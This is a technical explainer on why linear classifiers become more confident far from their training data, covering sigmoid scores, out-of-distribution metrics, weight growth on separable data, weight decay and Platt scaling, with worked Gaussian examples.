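# Why linear classifiers grow more confident far from their training data, and what calibration can and cannot fix

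## What do a linear classifier's score, distance and confidence mean?

A classifier is a rule that assigns each input to one of a fixed list of classes, such as spam or not spam for an email, or cat, dog or horse for a photograph. A linear classifier separates the classes with a flat boundary. With two classes, it computes a single number from the input, the score, and the sign of the score decides the class. Linear classifiers go back at least to Ronald Fisher's work on two-group problems in the 1930s, and the last layer of a typical neural network classifier is one. Many linear classifiers also report a confidence, meaning a probability for the class they predict. That confidence tends to rise with distance from the boundary, even where there were no training data. To judge how serious this is and what could fix it, we need to distinguish the score, the distance and the confidence.

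### The score and the distance

An input arrives as a list of numbers, x = (x₁, …, x_d), known as its features. For an image these might be pixel brightnesses, for an email the counts of certain words. The classifier has a weight vector w, with one weight per feature, and a single extra number b, the bias. The score is

w·x + b = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_d x_d + b.

A positive score means one class and a negative score the other. The decision boundary is the set of inputs where the score is zero. It is a line if there are two features, a plane if there are three, and a hyperplane in general. The weight vector is perpendicular to the boundary.

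The score is closely related to how far an input lies from the boundary, but it is not the same number. Bishop (2006), in *Linear Models for Classification*, gets from one to the other in a couple of lines. Drop a perpendicular from x to the boundary and let it land at x⊥. Then x = x⊥ + r·w/||w||, where ||w|| is the length of w and r is the distance, positive on one side of the boundary and negative on the other. Put this into the formula for the score. The part from x⊥ vanishes, because x⊥ is on the boundary, and what remains is r||w||. So

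r = (w·x + b) / ||w||.

Doubling the weights w and the bias b doubles every score but leaves each input's class and distance from the boundary unchanged. The lecture notes for Stanford's machine-learning course CS229 therefore argue against using the raw score as a measure of confidence when the classifier outputs only a class, since rescaling can inflate the scores by any factor without changing a prediction.

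The same notes explain why distance from the boundary seems like a sensible guide to confidence. A slight change to the boundary would flip the class of an input just beside it, but not of one far away. This reasoning works well for inputs that resemble the training data, but it is less reliable elsewhere, because a small tilt moves the boundary a long way at points far from the data.

### The probability and the confidence

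To turn a score s into a probability, the usual choice is the sigmoid function,

σ(s) = 1 / (1 + e^(−s)),

which squashes the whole number line into the interval from 0 to 1. A score of 0 becomes 0.5, a score of 2 becomes 0.88, and a score of −2 becomes 0.12. Running the sigmoid backwards gives s = ln(p / (1 − p)), the logarithm of the odds. This is why people also call the score a logit, or log-odds. A score of 2 stands for odds of e², or about 7.4 to 1, and each further unit of score multiplies the odds by about 2.7.

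With more than two classes, the classifier computes a score s_k = w_k·x + b_k for each class k. The softmax function converts these scores into probabilities, where the probability of class k is e^(s_k) divided by the sum of e^(s_j) over all classes j. With two classes, the probability of one class is the sigmoid of its score minus the other's.

A well-fitted model estimates the posterior probability, which is the probability of a class given the input. A classifier's confidence is the probability it gives to the class it predicts. With K classes, confidence can't fall below 1/K, so the minimum for two classes is 0.5.

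An example in the plane makes all of these quantities computable by hand. Suppose that two classes are equally common. Inputs from the left class scatter around the point (−1, 0) and inputs from the right class around (+1, 0), both following a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution with variance 1 in each direction and no correlation, so that the covariance matrix is the identity. By Bayes' rule, the log-odds for the right class are the difference between the two log-densities:

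−½[(x₁ − 1)² + x₂²] + ½[(x₁ + 1)² + x₂²] = 2x₁.

The squared terms cancel, so the ideal classifier for this problem is exactly linear, with w = (2, 0) and b = 0. The boundary is the vertical axis, and the signed distance from it is x₁.

| Input | Score | Signed distance from boundary | Confidence | Distance to nearest class centre |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| (1, 0) | 2 | 1 | 0.88 | 0 |
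| (10, 0) | 20 | 10 | 1 − 0.000000002 | 9 |
| (0, 50) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 50 |

The point (1, 0) is the centre of the right class, and so its most typical member, and it gets a confidence of 0.88. The point (10, 0) gets a confidence about two billionths short of 1. The chance that a draw from the right class lands 9 or more units from its centre is e^(−81/2), roughly 3 in a billion billion, so a training set would almost certainly contain no point that far out. The point (0, 50) is even more remote and gets a confidence of exactly 0.5, the lowest possible. Both points are far from all the data, but their confidences differ because (10, 0) is far from the boundary and (0, 50) lies on it.

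If an input at (10, 0) came from one of the two classes, it almost certainly came from the predicted one, so the probability is correct. But the posterior only compares the two classes and leaves out how badly both fit the input. The 0.5 at (0, 50) is not a reliable warning either, because it depends on the boundary being exactly vertical. Tilting the boundary by two degrees about the origin raises the confidence at that point to 0.97.

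### Two ways of choosing the weights

In practice the Gaussians are unknown, so an algorithm has to find w and b from labelled examples. Two standard methods do this with different aims.

Logistic regression picks the weights that make the observed labels most probable. It does this by minimizing the total loss over the training examples, where each example's loss is −ln p and p is the probability that the sigmoid assigns to its true class. An example with p = 0.88 adds 0.13 to the total, while a confident mistake with p = 0.01 adds 4.6. The best weights have no closed formula, so the algorithm improves them step by step. Each step moves w along the examples' feature vectors, each weighted in proportion to the gap between the label (0 or 1) and the current predicted probability of class 1. On enough data from the two-Gaussian example, the procedure would settle very close to w = (2, 0) and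 b = 0.

The support vector machine (SVM) starts from geometry instead. If some hyperplane separates the two classes, the SVM chooses the one whose nearest training example is as far away as possible. Stanford CS229 turns this into a tractable problem by using the freedom to rescale. Label the classes y = +1 and y = −1, and fix the scale so that the nearest examples have y(w·x + b) = 1. Their distance is then 1/||w||, and making it large means making ||w|| small:

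minimise ½||w||², subject to y(w·x + b) ≥ 1 for every training example.

Where the classes overlap, as the two Gaussians do, no hyperplane meets all the constraints. The SVM then allows examples to fall short of 1, with a penalty proportional to the shortfall, called the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − y(w·x + b)). An example on the correct side of the boundary has zero loss if its score exceeds 1 in magnitude, whether it is 1.5 or 15, and removing that example from the training set would not change the solution. The examples that determine the boundary are called support vectors.

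Only logistic regression yields a probability directly, because the logistic and hinge losses have different minimizers. ETH Zurich's *Population minimizers of different loss functions*, a one-page table, lists the score that minimizes each expected loss, given unlimited data and a score free to take any value at each input. For the logistic loss, it is the log-odds. For the hinge loss, it is +1 where the positive class has a probability above one half and −1 where it has less. At an input where the positive class has probability η, the expected hinge loss of a score f between −1 and 1 is 1 + (1 − 2η)f. This is linear in f, so the minimum is at −1 or +1. In the Gaussian example, the ideal hinge score is +1 at both (1, 0) and (10, 0), though the true odds are about 7 to 1 at the first point and about 485 million to 1 at the second.

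A linear SVM can't produce such a step, so its scores grow with distance like those of any linear classifier. But its training doesn't tie the size of a score to a probability, so Platt (1999) fitted a sigmoid to the scores after training to get probabilities for later processing.

### Unfamiliar, ambiguous and adversarial inputs

Both methods assume that test inputs come from the same distribution as the training data, which Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues (2021) call the closed-set assumption in *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection*. An out-of-distribution (OOD) input violates this assumption. For example, a classifier of cats and dogs will label a chest X-ray cat or dog, because those are the only labels it has. The aim of OOD detection is to classify familiar inputs correctly and flag the ones that should get no label. Two closely related fields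 are open-set recognition, where the unknown classes usually come from the same dataset as the known ones, and novelty detection, where all of the training data count as one normal class. Salehi and colleagues note that researchers often use the names interchangeably.

Whether an input is OOD depends on where it came from, and its position may not reveal this. If inputs of a third kind happened to cluster around (1, 0), they would be OOD, but a classifier with only these two features could not distinguish them from the right-hand class.

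The point (0, 0) is ambiguous. It lies between two well-populated clusters, where the classes are equally likely, so 0.5 is the correct confidence and more training data would not change it. The point (0, 50) also gets 0.5, but there is no training data near it. A user who sees only the confidence can't tell these two cases apart.

Adversarial examples are inputs that someone has deliberately altered slightly to change the classifier's decision. In the plane, such a change is hard to hide, because an attacker has to move (1, 0) by 1 to flip its label, and that is as much as the natural spread of the class. But an image has thousands of features. If the attacker changes each pixel by a small amount ε, in the direction set by the sign of its weight, a linear classifier's score shifts by ε times the sum of the absolute weights, which can be large even when no single pixel changes visibly. Hein,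 Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, treat adversarial examples as a related but different problem from high confidence far from the data. The two problems overlap somewhat because, as they also point out, an adversarial image is typically out-of-distribution in the strict sense, even though it is very close to a real one.

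### Three numbers for comparing familiar and unfamiliar inputs

To serve as a warning, confidence should be lower on OOD inputs than on familiar ones. Researchers commonly report three metrics to show whether it is.

Suppose the two-Gaussian classifier receives 20 familiar inputs. Its confidence is 0.95 on eight of them, 0.88 on seven, 0.73 on four and 0.55 on one that is close to the boundary. We then add four OOD inputs.

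| OOD input | Confidence | Familiar inputs with higher confidence | Accepted at a threshold of 0.73? |
|---|---|---|---|
| (10, 0) | 1.00 | 0 of 20 | yes |
| (−0.75, 60) | 0.82 | 15 of 20 | yes |
| (0.3, −40) | 0.65 | 19 of 20 | no |
| (0, 50) | 0.50 | 20 of 20 | no |

The mean maximum confidence (MMC) is the average confidence over a set of inputs. Here it is 0.86 for the familiar set and 0.74 for the OOD set. It should be lower for the OOD set, and it is, but the average doesn't show that the most confident of all 24 predictions is on an OOD input.

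The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a randomly chosen familiar input has higher confidence than a randomly chosen OOD input, with ties counting half. There are 20 × 4 = 80 pairs of one familiar and one OOD input, and the familiar input has the higher confidence in 0 + 15 + 19 + 20 = 54 of them, so the AUROC is 0.675. Guessing would score 0.5 and perfect separation 1.

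The false-positive rate at 95% true positives is a more practical measure. It is the share of OOD inputs that pass when the threshold is set so that 95% of familiar inputs pass. Here 95% means 19 of the 20 familiar inputs, which puts the threshold at 0.73. Two of the four OOD inputs also pass, so the rate is 50%.

These figures can give different impressions of the same classifier. Hein and colleagues trained a neural network in the ordinary way on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures of animals and vehicles, and then showed it photographs of house numbers. The MMC was 0.95 on familiar test pictures and 0.80 on the house numbers. The AUROC was fairly high, at 0.85, but the threshold that passed 95% of the familiar pictures also passed 78% of the house numbers. The AUROC can also fall far below 0.5. It was 0.035 when the researchers adjusted images of random noise to raise the network's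 confidence, so in a random pair of one familiar picture and one noise image, the noise nearly always had the higher confidence. None of the three figures measures how often the predicted class is correct, which calibration measures such as the expected calibration error (ECE) take into account.

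## Why does the score keep rising where there are no data?

In the two-Gaussian example, the most confident of the 24 predictions was on the input at (10, 0), nine units from the nearest class centre. This happened because a linear score changes at a constant rate along any straight line, whether or not there are data nearby. Growing more confident far from the data is not necessarily a mistake, because for some problems the exact probability behaves the same way.

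### The score along a straight line

Start from an input x₀ with score s₀ and move away from it in a straight line. Let u be a vector of length 1 that points in the direction of travel, so that after t units the input is x₀ + t·u. Its score is

w·(x₀ + t·u) + b = s₀ + t(w·u).

The number w·u doesn't depend on t, so the score changes as fast between t = 1,000 and t = 1,001 as it does in the middle of the training data. The rate is ||w|| times the cosine of the angle between u and w. The score changes fastest when u is perpendicular to the boundary and stays constant only when u is parallel to it.

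In the example, w = (2, 0). Moving right from (1, 0) raises the score by 2 per unit, and the gap between the confidence and 1 shrinks tenfold about every 1.15 units. Along a straight path that leaves the boundary at an angle of one degree, the score rises by only 0.035 per unit, but the confidence still passes 0.99 after about 132 units. Moving left from (1, 0) lowers the score. The confidence falls to 0.5 at the boundary, then rises again for the other class.

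The far-away confidence is the limit of the confidence as an input moves to infinity along a fixed direction. For a linear classifier with a sigmoid it is 1 in every direction that isn't exactly parallel to the boundary. With more than two classes, the score of class k changes at the rate w_k·u. The class with the largest rate eventually leads the others by a margin that grows without limit, so its softmax probability tends to 1 unless there is a tie for first place. (Hein and colleagues proved the same limit for neural networks made of linear pieces.)

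The score can rise slowly when there are many features, because most directions are then nearly parallel to the boundary. With 1,000 features, the cosine between w and a random direction has an average absolute value of about 0.025, so the score typically changes at about a fortieth of its maximum rate.

The training data affect the score and the confidence only through w and b, which are three numbers in two dimensions. Suppose one training set has a thousand examples around (10, 0) and another has none within nine units of that point. If both sets give the same w and b, the two classifiers have the same confidence at (10, 0).

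### The exact posterior does the same

One could put this down to careless extrapolation, a straight line continued past the data that support it. But the straight line is exactly right for the two Gaussians in the example, and for any Gaussian classes that share a covariance matrix Σ, which describes how widely the features spread and how they correlate. Let μ_k be the mean of class k. Apart from a constant that is the same for both classes, the log-density of class k is

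−½(x − μ_k)ᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ_k) = −½xᵀΣ⁻¹x + μ_kᵀΣ⁻¹x − ½μ_kᵀΣ⁻¹μ_k.

As before, the log-odds are the difference between the two log-densities, now with ln(π₁/π₂) added for the class frequencies π₁ and π₂. The term −½xᵀΣ⁻¹x cancels, and what remains is w·x + b, with

w = Σ⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₂) and b = −½μ₁ᵀΣ⁻¹μ₁ + ½μ₂ᵀΣ⁻¹μ₂ + ln(π₁/π₂).

The class frequencies appear only in b, so, as *Linear Models for Classification* points out, changing them shifts the boundary without turning it. If the right-hand class in the example were nine times as common as the left, the boundary would move from x₁ = 0 to about x₁ = −1.1, but the score would still rise by 2 per unit of x₁.

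The term that cancels is the only quadratic one, and it makes a Gaussian density fall towards zero far from its centre. Without it, the log-odds don't measure how far the input is from both classes together. They still grow along the line through the centres, so the exact posterior also tends to 1.

Besides Gaussians, the same chapter derives linear log-odds for yes-or-no features that are independent within each class, an assumption known as naive Bayes. An email described by such features can't move infinitely far from the training data, but its score can still grow large as many words add to it. Thirty words that are each twice as likely in spam as in ordinary mail multiply the odds of spam by 2³⁰, about a billion. This factor is correct if the words are independent within each class, but far too large if they tend to occur together.

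### A ratio of two tiny densities

The table gives the density of each class at four points, as a fraction of the density at the class's own centre.

| Input | Right class | Left class | Ratio | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0.14 | 7.4 | 0.88 |
| (4, 0) | 0.011 | 0.0000037 | 2,981 | 0.9997 |
| (10, 0) | 3 × 10⁻¹⁸ | 5 × 10⁻²⁷ | 485 million | 1 − 2 × 10⁻⁹ |
| (0, 50) | 8 × 10⁻⁵⁴⁴ | 8 × 10⁻⁵⁴⁴ | 1 | 0.5 |

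At (10, 0) the right class has almost no density, but the left class has far less. When the classes are equally common, the posterior depends only on the ratio of the two densities, so a given ratio produces the same posterior whether the densities are ordinary or tiny.

*Generalized ODIN* (2020) writes a classifier's output as a quotient. The numerator is the probability that an input both comes from the training distribution and belongs to a given class. The denominator is the probability that it comes from the training distribution. If these are 0.0009 and 0.001, the output is 0.9, although the input almost certainly comes from outside the training distribution. Ordinary training does not provide the denominator. As *Your Classifier Can Be Secretly a Likelihood-Based OOD Detector* (2024) notes, supervised classifiers estimate the posterior and not the density of the inputs.

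Detecting unfamiliar inputs is a different task from classification and has a different solution, even in this simple Gaussian setting. *Provable Guarantees for Understanding Out-of-distribution Detection* (2021) contrasts the best classifier, which applies a softmax to linear scores, with the ideal detector, which thresholds the density so that, say, 95% of familiar inputs pass. A rough version for the plane would accept an input only if it lies within 2.45 units of a class centre. At least 95% of familiar inputs would pass, including the ambiguous one at (0, 0), and both (10, 0) and (0, 50) would fail. Ranking inputs by the classifier's score gives nearly the reverse order. *Towards In-distribution Compatibility in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2022) gives an example of an outlier that has a lower likelihood than a typical class member but a higher score.

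Density alone is not enough to identify unfamiliar inputs. *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection* (2022) rejects the beliefs that unfamiliar inputs must have lower density and that low density means a lack of samples. A Gaussian with many features shows how both can fail. With 1,000 features of variance 1, a typical draw lies about 32 units from the centre, where the density is around 10⁻²¹⁷ of its peak. This is far smaller than the 3 × 10⁻¹⁸ in the table, yet it is where the samples are. An input at the centre has the highest density, but practically no sample lands near it. The paper recommends comparing densities under two datasets instead of relying on one density.

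### If the tails are not Gaussian

So the confidence at (10, 0) is correct provided that the input came from one of the two classes and that both classes have Gaussian tails. To see how much depends on the tails, drop the second coordinate and replace the Gaussians with Cauchy distributions centred at −1 and +1. A Cauchy density is also bell-shaped, but far from its centre it falls only with the square of the distance. The densities are proportional to 1/(1 + (x + 1)²) and 1/(1 + (x − 1)²), and Bayes' rule gives the right class a probability of

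½ + x/(x² + 2).

This rises to 0.85 at about x = 1.4 and then falls back towards 0.5, because far from both centres, being two units closer to one than to the other hardly changes the ratio.

The next table compares this with the original Gaussians and with a pair whose left-hand class has a standard deviation of 2 instead of 1. Each entry is the exact probability of the right-hand class.

| x | Equal Gaussians | Cauchy | Left Gaussian twice as wide |
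|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.77 |
| 2 | 0.98 | 0.83 | 0.79 |
| 4 | 0.9997 | 0.72 | 0.34 |
| 10 | 1 − 2 × 10⁻⁹ | 0.60 | 2 × 10⁻¹¹ |

At x = 0.5 the three problems are almost indistinguishable. At x = 10 the answers are certainty, near-ignorance and certainty of the opposite.

The last column comes from the quadratic terms, which no longer cancel when the covariances differ. For a single feature, *Structured Matrix Scaling for Multi-Class Calibration* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2026) gives the coefficient of x² in the log-odds as 1/(2σ₋²) − 1/(2σ₊²), where σ₋ and σ₊ are the standard deviations of the two classes. The coefficient is zero only if the standard deviations are equal. Here it is −3/8, and the full log-odds are −0.375x² + 1.25x + 0.32. The right class is more probable only between about −0.24 and 3.57. At x = 10, the input is 9 standard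 deviations from the right centre but only 5.5 from the left, because the left class is wider.

With unequal spreads, the posterior probability of the wider class therefore still tends to 1 far from the data on both sides, and faster than before. If the wider class is on the left, a linear classifier whose score rises to the right will predict the right-hand class at x = 10 with great confidence and nearly always be wrong.

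Cauchy tails are heavy enough to show up in the training data. About 8% of the right class would lie beyond x = 5, whereas a thousand examples from the equal Gaussians would have less than a 2% chance of including even one that far out. But a class could also follow a Gaussian closely for four standard deviations and thin out more slowly after that. A thousand examples would probably look the same as if the class were Gaussian throughout, and the posterior at x = 10 would depend entirely on the part of the tail they missed. Even where the data do reveal a bend in the log-odds, a linear score can't follow it, because training can change only the slope and the offset.

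### If the input belongs to neither class

A linear classifier trained to detect fever from temperatures between 36 and 40 °C should assign a higher probability of fever at 41.5 °C than at 39 °C, and it does, even though its training data included no patient that hot. Its score keeps rising with temperature, so it assigns a still higher probability at 400 °C, a reading that can only come from a broken thermometer.

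The broken thermometer is a third source of inputs, absent from training. Rudd, Jain and colleagues (2015) explain in *The Extreme Value Machine* that an ordinary classifier's posterior covers only the known classes. If unknown classes can appear, the correct posterior must include them too, but no one can fit a distribution to unseen classes. They describe high confidence far from known data as "very misleading" when it comes from signed distance to a boundary, or from a calibrated version of that distance. They call the underlying hazard open space risk.

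Meinke and Hein (2019), in *Towards neural networks that provably know when they don't know*, write the fuller posterior down by adding a single catch-all distribution for other inputs. If there are M classes, and an input from elsewhere has no bearing on any of them, then

p(y | x) = [p(y | x, known)·p(x | known)·p(known) + (1/M)·p(x | other)·p(other)] / [p(x | known)·p(known) + p(x | other)·p(other)].

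This is a weighted average of the usual posterior and the uniform value 1/M. The weights depend on how well each source accounts for the input.

Suppose that one input in a thousand in the plane comes from another source, a Gaussian centered at the origin with a standard deviation of 10. At (1, 0) the odds are about 57,000 to 1 that the input belongs to a known class, and the confidence stays at 0.88. At (10, 0) the odds are almost 5 trillion to 1 that it doesn't, and the confidence drops to 0.5. The odds are even at about x₁ = 5.7. Even if the other source supplied only one input in a billion, the odds at (10, 0) would still favor it by almost 5 million to 1.

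So the near-certainty at (10, 0) requires assuming that foreign inputs are almost impossible, which is a much stronger assumption than that they are rare. The result also depends on how wide the catch-all density is. Meinke and Hein prove that confidence falls to 1/M far from the data if the components of the catch-all density are wider than those of the density for known inputs. If they were narrower, the known classes would again be the better explanation for distant inputs, and the high confidence would return. The labelled training data can't determine the catch-all density, so someone has to choose it.

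### What sets the slope

How quickly the confidence saturates depends on ||w||, the length of w. For the two Gaussians, the right length is 2. But if some hyperplane separates the training examples perfectly, no finite length is best. Doubling any w and b that classify every example correctly moves each score further to its correct side, which reduces each example's loss. Repeated doubling brings the total loss closer to zero, though it never reaches it. In the limit, the sigmoid becomes a step function, and every training example gets a probability of 1 for its correct class. *Linear Models for Classification* warns that this happens even with a large dataset if the data are separable.

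Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, worked out how the weights grow under gradient descent, the step-by-step procedure that usually trains logistic regression. The simplest case has one weight w, no bias, and two training examples, a positive one at x = 1 and a negative one at x = −1. The average loss is ln(1 + e^(−w)), and a gradient step of size 1 adds 1/(1 + e^w) to w. Once w is large, each step adds roughly e^(−w), so w grows like the logarithm of the number of steps. After 1,000 steps w is about 6.9, and after a million it is about 13.8.

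The general theorem has the same form. On any separable dataset, with small enough steps, the weights after t steps are

w(t) = ŵ ln t + a remainder,

where ŵ is the solution of the support vector machine from the previous section (counting the bias as one more weight). The remainder stays bounded for almost all datasets. The SVM appears because an example's pull on the weights fades exponentially as its score grows. Before long, nearly all of the pull comes from the examples with the lowest scores, which are the support vectors. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, describes the late phase of training as one that lengthens w while slowly rotating it towards the SVM direction. Other training methods may settle on a different direction, as Soudry and colleagues found for the popular method Adam, but none can drive the loss to zero without lengthening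 w indefinitely.

Further training raises the score most for inputs far from the data. Between step 1,000 and step 1,000,000, the score rises by 6.9 at x = 1 and by 69 at x = 10, even with no new data.

Separable data are common. When a problem has at least as many features as training examples, some hyperplane fits any set of labels, including randomly wrong ones, unless the examples' feature vectors are linearly dependent. Training then pushes the fitted probabilities toward 0 or 1, even though the true ones may be nowhere near either. Wu, Bartlett and colleagues (2025) proved in *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression* that as ||w|| grows without limit in such problems, the average squared gap between fitted and true probabilities stays above a positive constant. The expected loss on new inputs goes to infinity, because some of them fall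 on the wrong side of the boundary with ever larger scores.

Soudry and colleagues saw a similar pattern in a neural network trained on CIFAR-10 without weight decay. Between the 50th and the 4,000th pass through the training set, the length of the last layer's weights grew from 13.6 to 27.5. Error on held-out images fell from 12.4% to 8.9%, but the held-out loss more than doubled, from 0.52 to 1.18, because the probabilities the network assigned to the classes got worse.

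They conclude that a rising held-out loss is no reason to stop training, and they recommend watching the error rate instead. Wu and colleagues see more reason to stop early. They describe noisy, high-dimensional problems in which any classifier that fits all the training labels needs exponentially many examples to approach the best possible error rate, whereas early stopping needs only polynomially many. The better choice for accuracy probably depends on how noisy the labels are. Both papers imply that longer training on separable data inflates confidence.

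### What weight decay can limit

Weight decay is the usual way to keep w from growing without limit. It adds a penalty of (λ/2)||w||² to the average loss, where λ sets the penalty's strength. For every positive λ, a single w of finite length minimizes the total. In the two-example problem, this w satisfies 1/(1 + e^w) = λw.

| Penalty λ | Slope w | Confidence at x = 1 | Confidence at x = 10 | Confidence reaches 0.99 at |
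|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 5.25 | 0.995 | 1 − 2 × 10⁻²³ | x = 0.9 |
| 0.01 | 3.36 | 0.97 | 1 − 3 × 10⁻¹⁵ | x = 1.4 |
| 0.1 | 1.63 | 0.84 | 1 − 8 × 10⁻⁸ | x = 2.8 |
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.98 | x = 11.5 |

A stronger penalty moves the point of near-certainty farther out but can't remove it, because the score is still a straight line with a non-zero slope. It also lowers the confidence everywhere. A penalty strong enough to lower the confidence at x = 10 to 0.98 also lowers it to 0.60 at x = 1, a training example that the classifier labels correctly.

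Stopping training early limits the weights much as a penalty does. Wu and colleagues show that t steps of size η, starting from zero, produce a weight vector between 0.585 and 3.415 times as long as the one from a penalty of λ = 1/(ηt). In the two-example problem, 1,000 steps of size 1 give a slope of 6.9, against 5.25 for λ = 0.001. They also prove that if the true log-odds are linear and the stopping time is ideal, the fitted probabilities approach the true ones as the data grow. But the true slope is then above zero unless the features carry no information about the class, so even a perfect fit's confidence approaches 1 far from the data.

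Hein and colleagues say weight decay is well known to reduce overconfidence, so they included it in their baseline. The network in the previous section that averaged a confidence of 0.80 on photographs of house numbers was trained with weight decay.

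## What do squashing and calibrating the score change?

Weight decay and early stopping limit the weights during training. Post-hoc calibration happens after training and leaves the classifier unchanged. It uses labelled examples held back from training to adjust how scores are converted into probabilities. With two classes, the common methods all use a function g that takes the score s and returns g(s), the probability of the positive class. The plain sigmoid is also such a function, but it is fixed in advance, while a calibrator's shape depends on the held-out data. In both cases, the score is g's only input, so g can't treat an input far from the training data differently from a nearby one with the same score.

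### Same score, same probability

In the two-Gaussian example, the score is 2x₁, so the class centre at (1, 0) and the remote input at (1, 50) both score 2. Any function g of the score gives both the same probability, g(2), so changing g cannot lower the confidence at the remote input without lowering it equally at the class centre.

Nearly all calibrators are also increasing functions, so a higher score never leads to a lower probability. A calibrator could lower the probability at (10, 0) from almost 1 to 0.9, but then every input with a score below 20 would get 0.9 or less, including practically all the familiar ones.

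The AUROC depends only on the order of the inputs, so a strictly increasing map leaves it unchanged. *Probability calibration*, a guide from the widely used Python library scikit-learn, points this out for the AUROC for ranking one class above the other by score. OOD detection instead ranks inputs by confidence, the larger of g(s) and 1 − g(s). That order is also the same for every strictly increasing g that treats the two classes symmetrically, so that g(−s) = 1 − g(s). No such g could improve on the 0.675 from the example with 20 familiar and four OOD inputs.

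A calibrator with an offset can change the confidence ranking of inputs on opposite sides of the boundary. Adding 1 to every score turns 2 into 3 and −2.5 into −1.5, so the first input now has higher confidence than the second. But two inputs that stay on the same side keep their order, and the most remote inputs stay near the top of the ranking.

### When the sigmoid runs out of digits

In exact arithmetic, the sigmoid never gives two different scores the same probability, but on a computer it can because of rounding. Double precision, the standard number format for scientific computing, has no number between 1 and about 1 + 2.2 × 10⁻¹⁶. Once e^(−s) falls to half that gap, at s = 53 ln 2, or about 36.7, 1 + e^(−s) rounds to 1 and the sigmoid returns exactly 1. In the example, every input to the right of x₁ = 18.4 therefore gets a probability of exactly 1. In single precision, which is common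 in neural network software, the limit is a score of about 16.6, so even the input at (10, 0) gets a probability of exactly 1.

Floating-point numbers are spaced much more finely near 0 than near 1, so a program can avoid rounding the other class's probability to zero by computing it directly. Lin, Lin and Weng give an example with log-odds of 64 in *A Note on Platt's Probabilistic Outputs for Support Vector Machines*. A simple C++ program that computes p and subtracts it from 1 returns zero, but the equivalent expression e^(−64)/(1 + e^(−64)) returns about 1.6 × 10⁻²⁸.

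A double-precision sigmoid rounds the probabilities for scores of 40 and 400 to exactly 1, so the original scores can't be recovered. Some calibration software takes probabilities as input and converts them back to log-odds, which gives infinity for a probability of exactly 1. Berta and colleagues clip the log-odds to between about -90 and 90, so both scores would come back as about 90. Storing the original scores preserves the ranking of very confident predictions.

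### Platt scaling

An SVM's predictions depend only on its support vectors, which can make them cheap to compute. Training a similar model directly for probabilities would have lost this advantage, so Platt kept the ordinary SVM and fitted

p = 1 / (1 + e^(As + B))

to its scores. A negative A makes p rise with s. This is logistic regression with the score as its only feature. If the score itself is linear, so that s = w·x + b, then the new log-odds are

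−As − B = (−Aw)·x − (Ab + B).

The calibrated classifier is therefore still linear, with rescaled weights and a shifted boundary. Its confidence still approaches 1 far from the data in almost every direction, provided A isn't zero. Platt scaling can also change some predicted classes, because the shift moves p = 0.5 to s = −B/A.

The SVM's own training examples are a poor choice for fitting A and B because many of them sit exactly on the margin, with scores of 1 or −1, and new examples won't. The lecture slides *Probabilistic Outputs for Support Vector Machines and Comparisons to Regularized Likelihood Methods*, which go through Platt's chapter of the same name, describe two practical alternatives. One is to set aside 30% of the data for fitting the sigmoid. The other is to split the data into three parts, train the SVM on two and score the third, and rotate until every part has been scored.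 More generally, any classifier does better on its training data than on new data, so a calibrator fitted on the training data gives probabilities too close to 0 and 1, according to the scikit-learn documentation.

Next, Platt replaced the labels 1 and 0 with slightly softer targets. With N₊ positive and N₋ negative examples, the targets are

t₊ = (N₊ + 1) / (N₊ + 2) and t₋ = 1 / (N₋ + 2).

*Probability Calibration Trees* (2018) explains that these values follow from Bayes' rule with a uniform prior over the labels of new data. Ten positives out of ten are then evidence for a probability of 11/12 and not for certainty. A and B are the values that minimize the usual logistic loss against these targets,

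−Σ [tᵢ ln pᵢ + (1 − tᵢ) ln(1 − pᵢ)].

Suppose the held-out set has ten positives that all score 1 and ten negatives that all score −1. With hard labels, no finite A is best, just as no finite w is best for separable training data. With the softer targets, the best fit has p = 11/12 at a score of 1, which gives A = −ln 11 ≈ −2.4 and B = 0. But at a score of 10, the fitted probability is 1 − 4 × 10⁻¹¹, even though the fit used only 20 examples, all with scores of 1 or −1. According to *Using Platt's scaling for calibration after undersampling* (2024), implementations often omit the softer targets.

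The last step is the minimization. It has only two unknowns, but Lin and colleagues found several faults in Platt's published pseudo-code. One loop used the target of a single example for all of them. The code replaced the logarithm of zero with −200. The search method, a version of Levenberg–Marquardt, had no guarantee of reaching the minimum. They proved that the loss is convex, so that it has no false minima, and switched to Newton's method with backtracking:

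1. Start from A = 0 and B = ln((N₋ + 1)/(N₊ + 1)), which gives every input the same probability, close to the share of positives.
2. Use the first and second derivatives of the loss to compute a step for A and B.
3. Halve the step until the loss falls by enough, then take it.
4. Repeat until both first derivatives are below 10⁻⁵ in size.

They also rewrote the loss so that 1 − p never appears in it. On 110 fitting problems from the shuttle dataset, Platt's algorithm (with the target error corrected) averaged 589 overflow errors and ended at a loss of 158.6. The new algorithm had no overflow errors and ended at 157.8. On a second dataset the two did equally well. The new algorithm has been part of LIBSVM, a popular SVM library, since version 2.6.

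### Why Platt chose a curve that only rises

Platt's sigmoid replaced a method that looked better founded. It fits one Gaussian to the scores of the positive examples and another to the scores of the negative ones, then applies Bayes' rule. If the two Gaussians share a variance, the result is a sigmoid. If each has its own, the log-odds are quadratic in the score, as² + bs + c. The coefficient a depends on the two spreads as in the earlier example with unequal Gaussians. For the other two, Berta and colleagues use the means m₊ and m₋, the standard deviations σ₊ and σ₋, and the class frequencies π₊ and π₋:

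- b = m₊/σ₊² − m₋/σ₋²
- c = ln(π₊σ₋ / π₋σ₊) + m₋²/(2σ₋²) − m₊²/(2σ₊²).

If the negative class's scores have the wider spread, a is negative and the probability falls again at high scores. For the earlier pair of Gaussians with the left class twice as wide, and with x as the score, the probability peaks at 0.80 when the score is 1.67.

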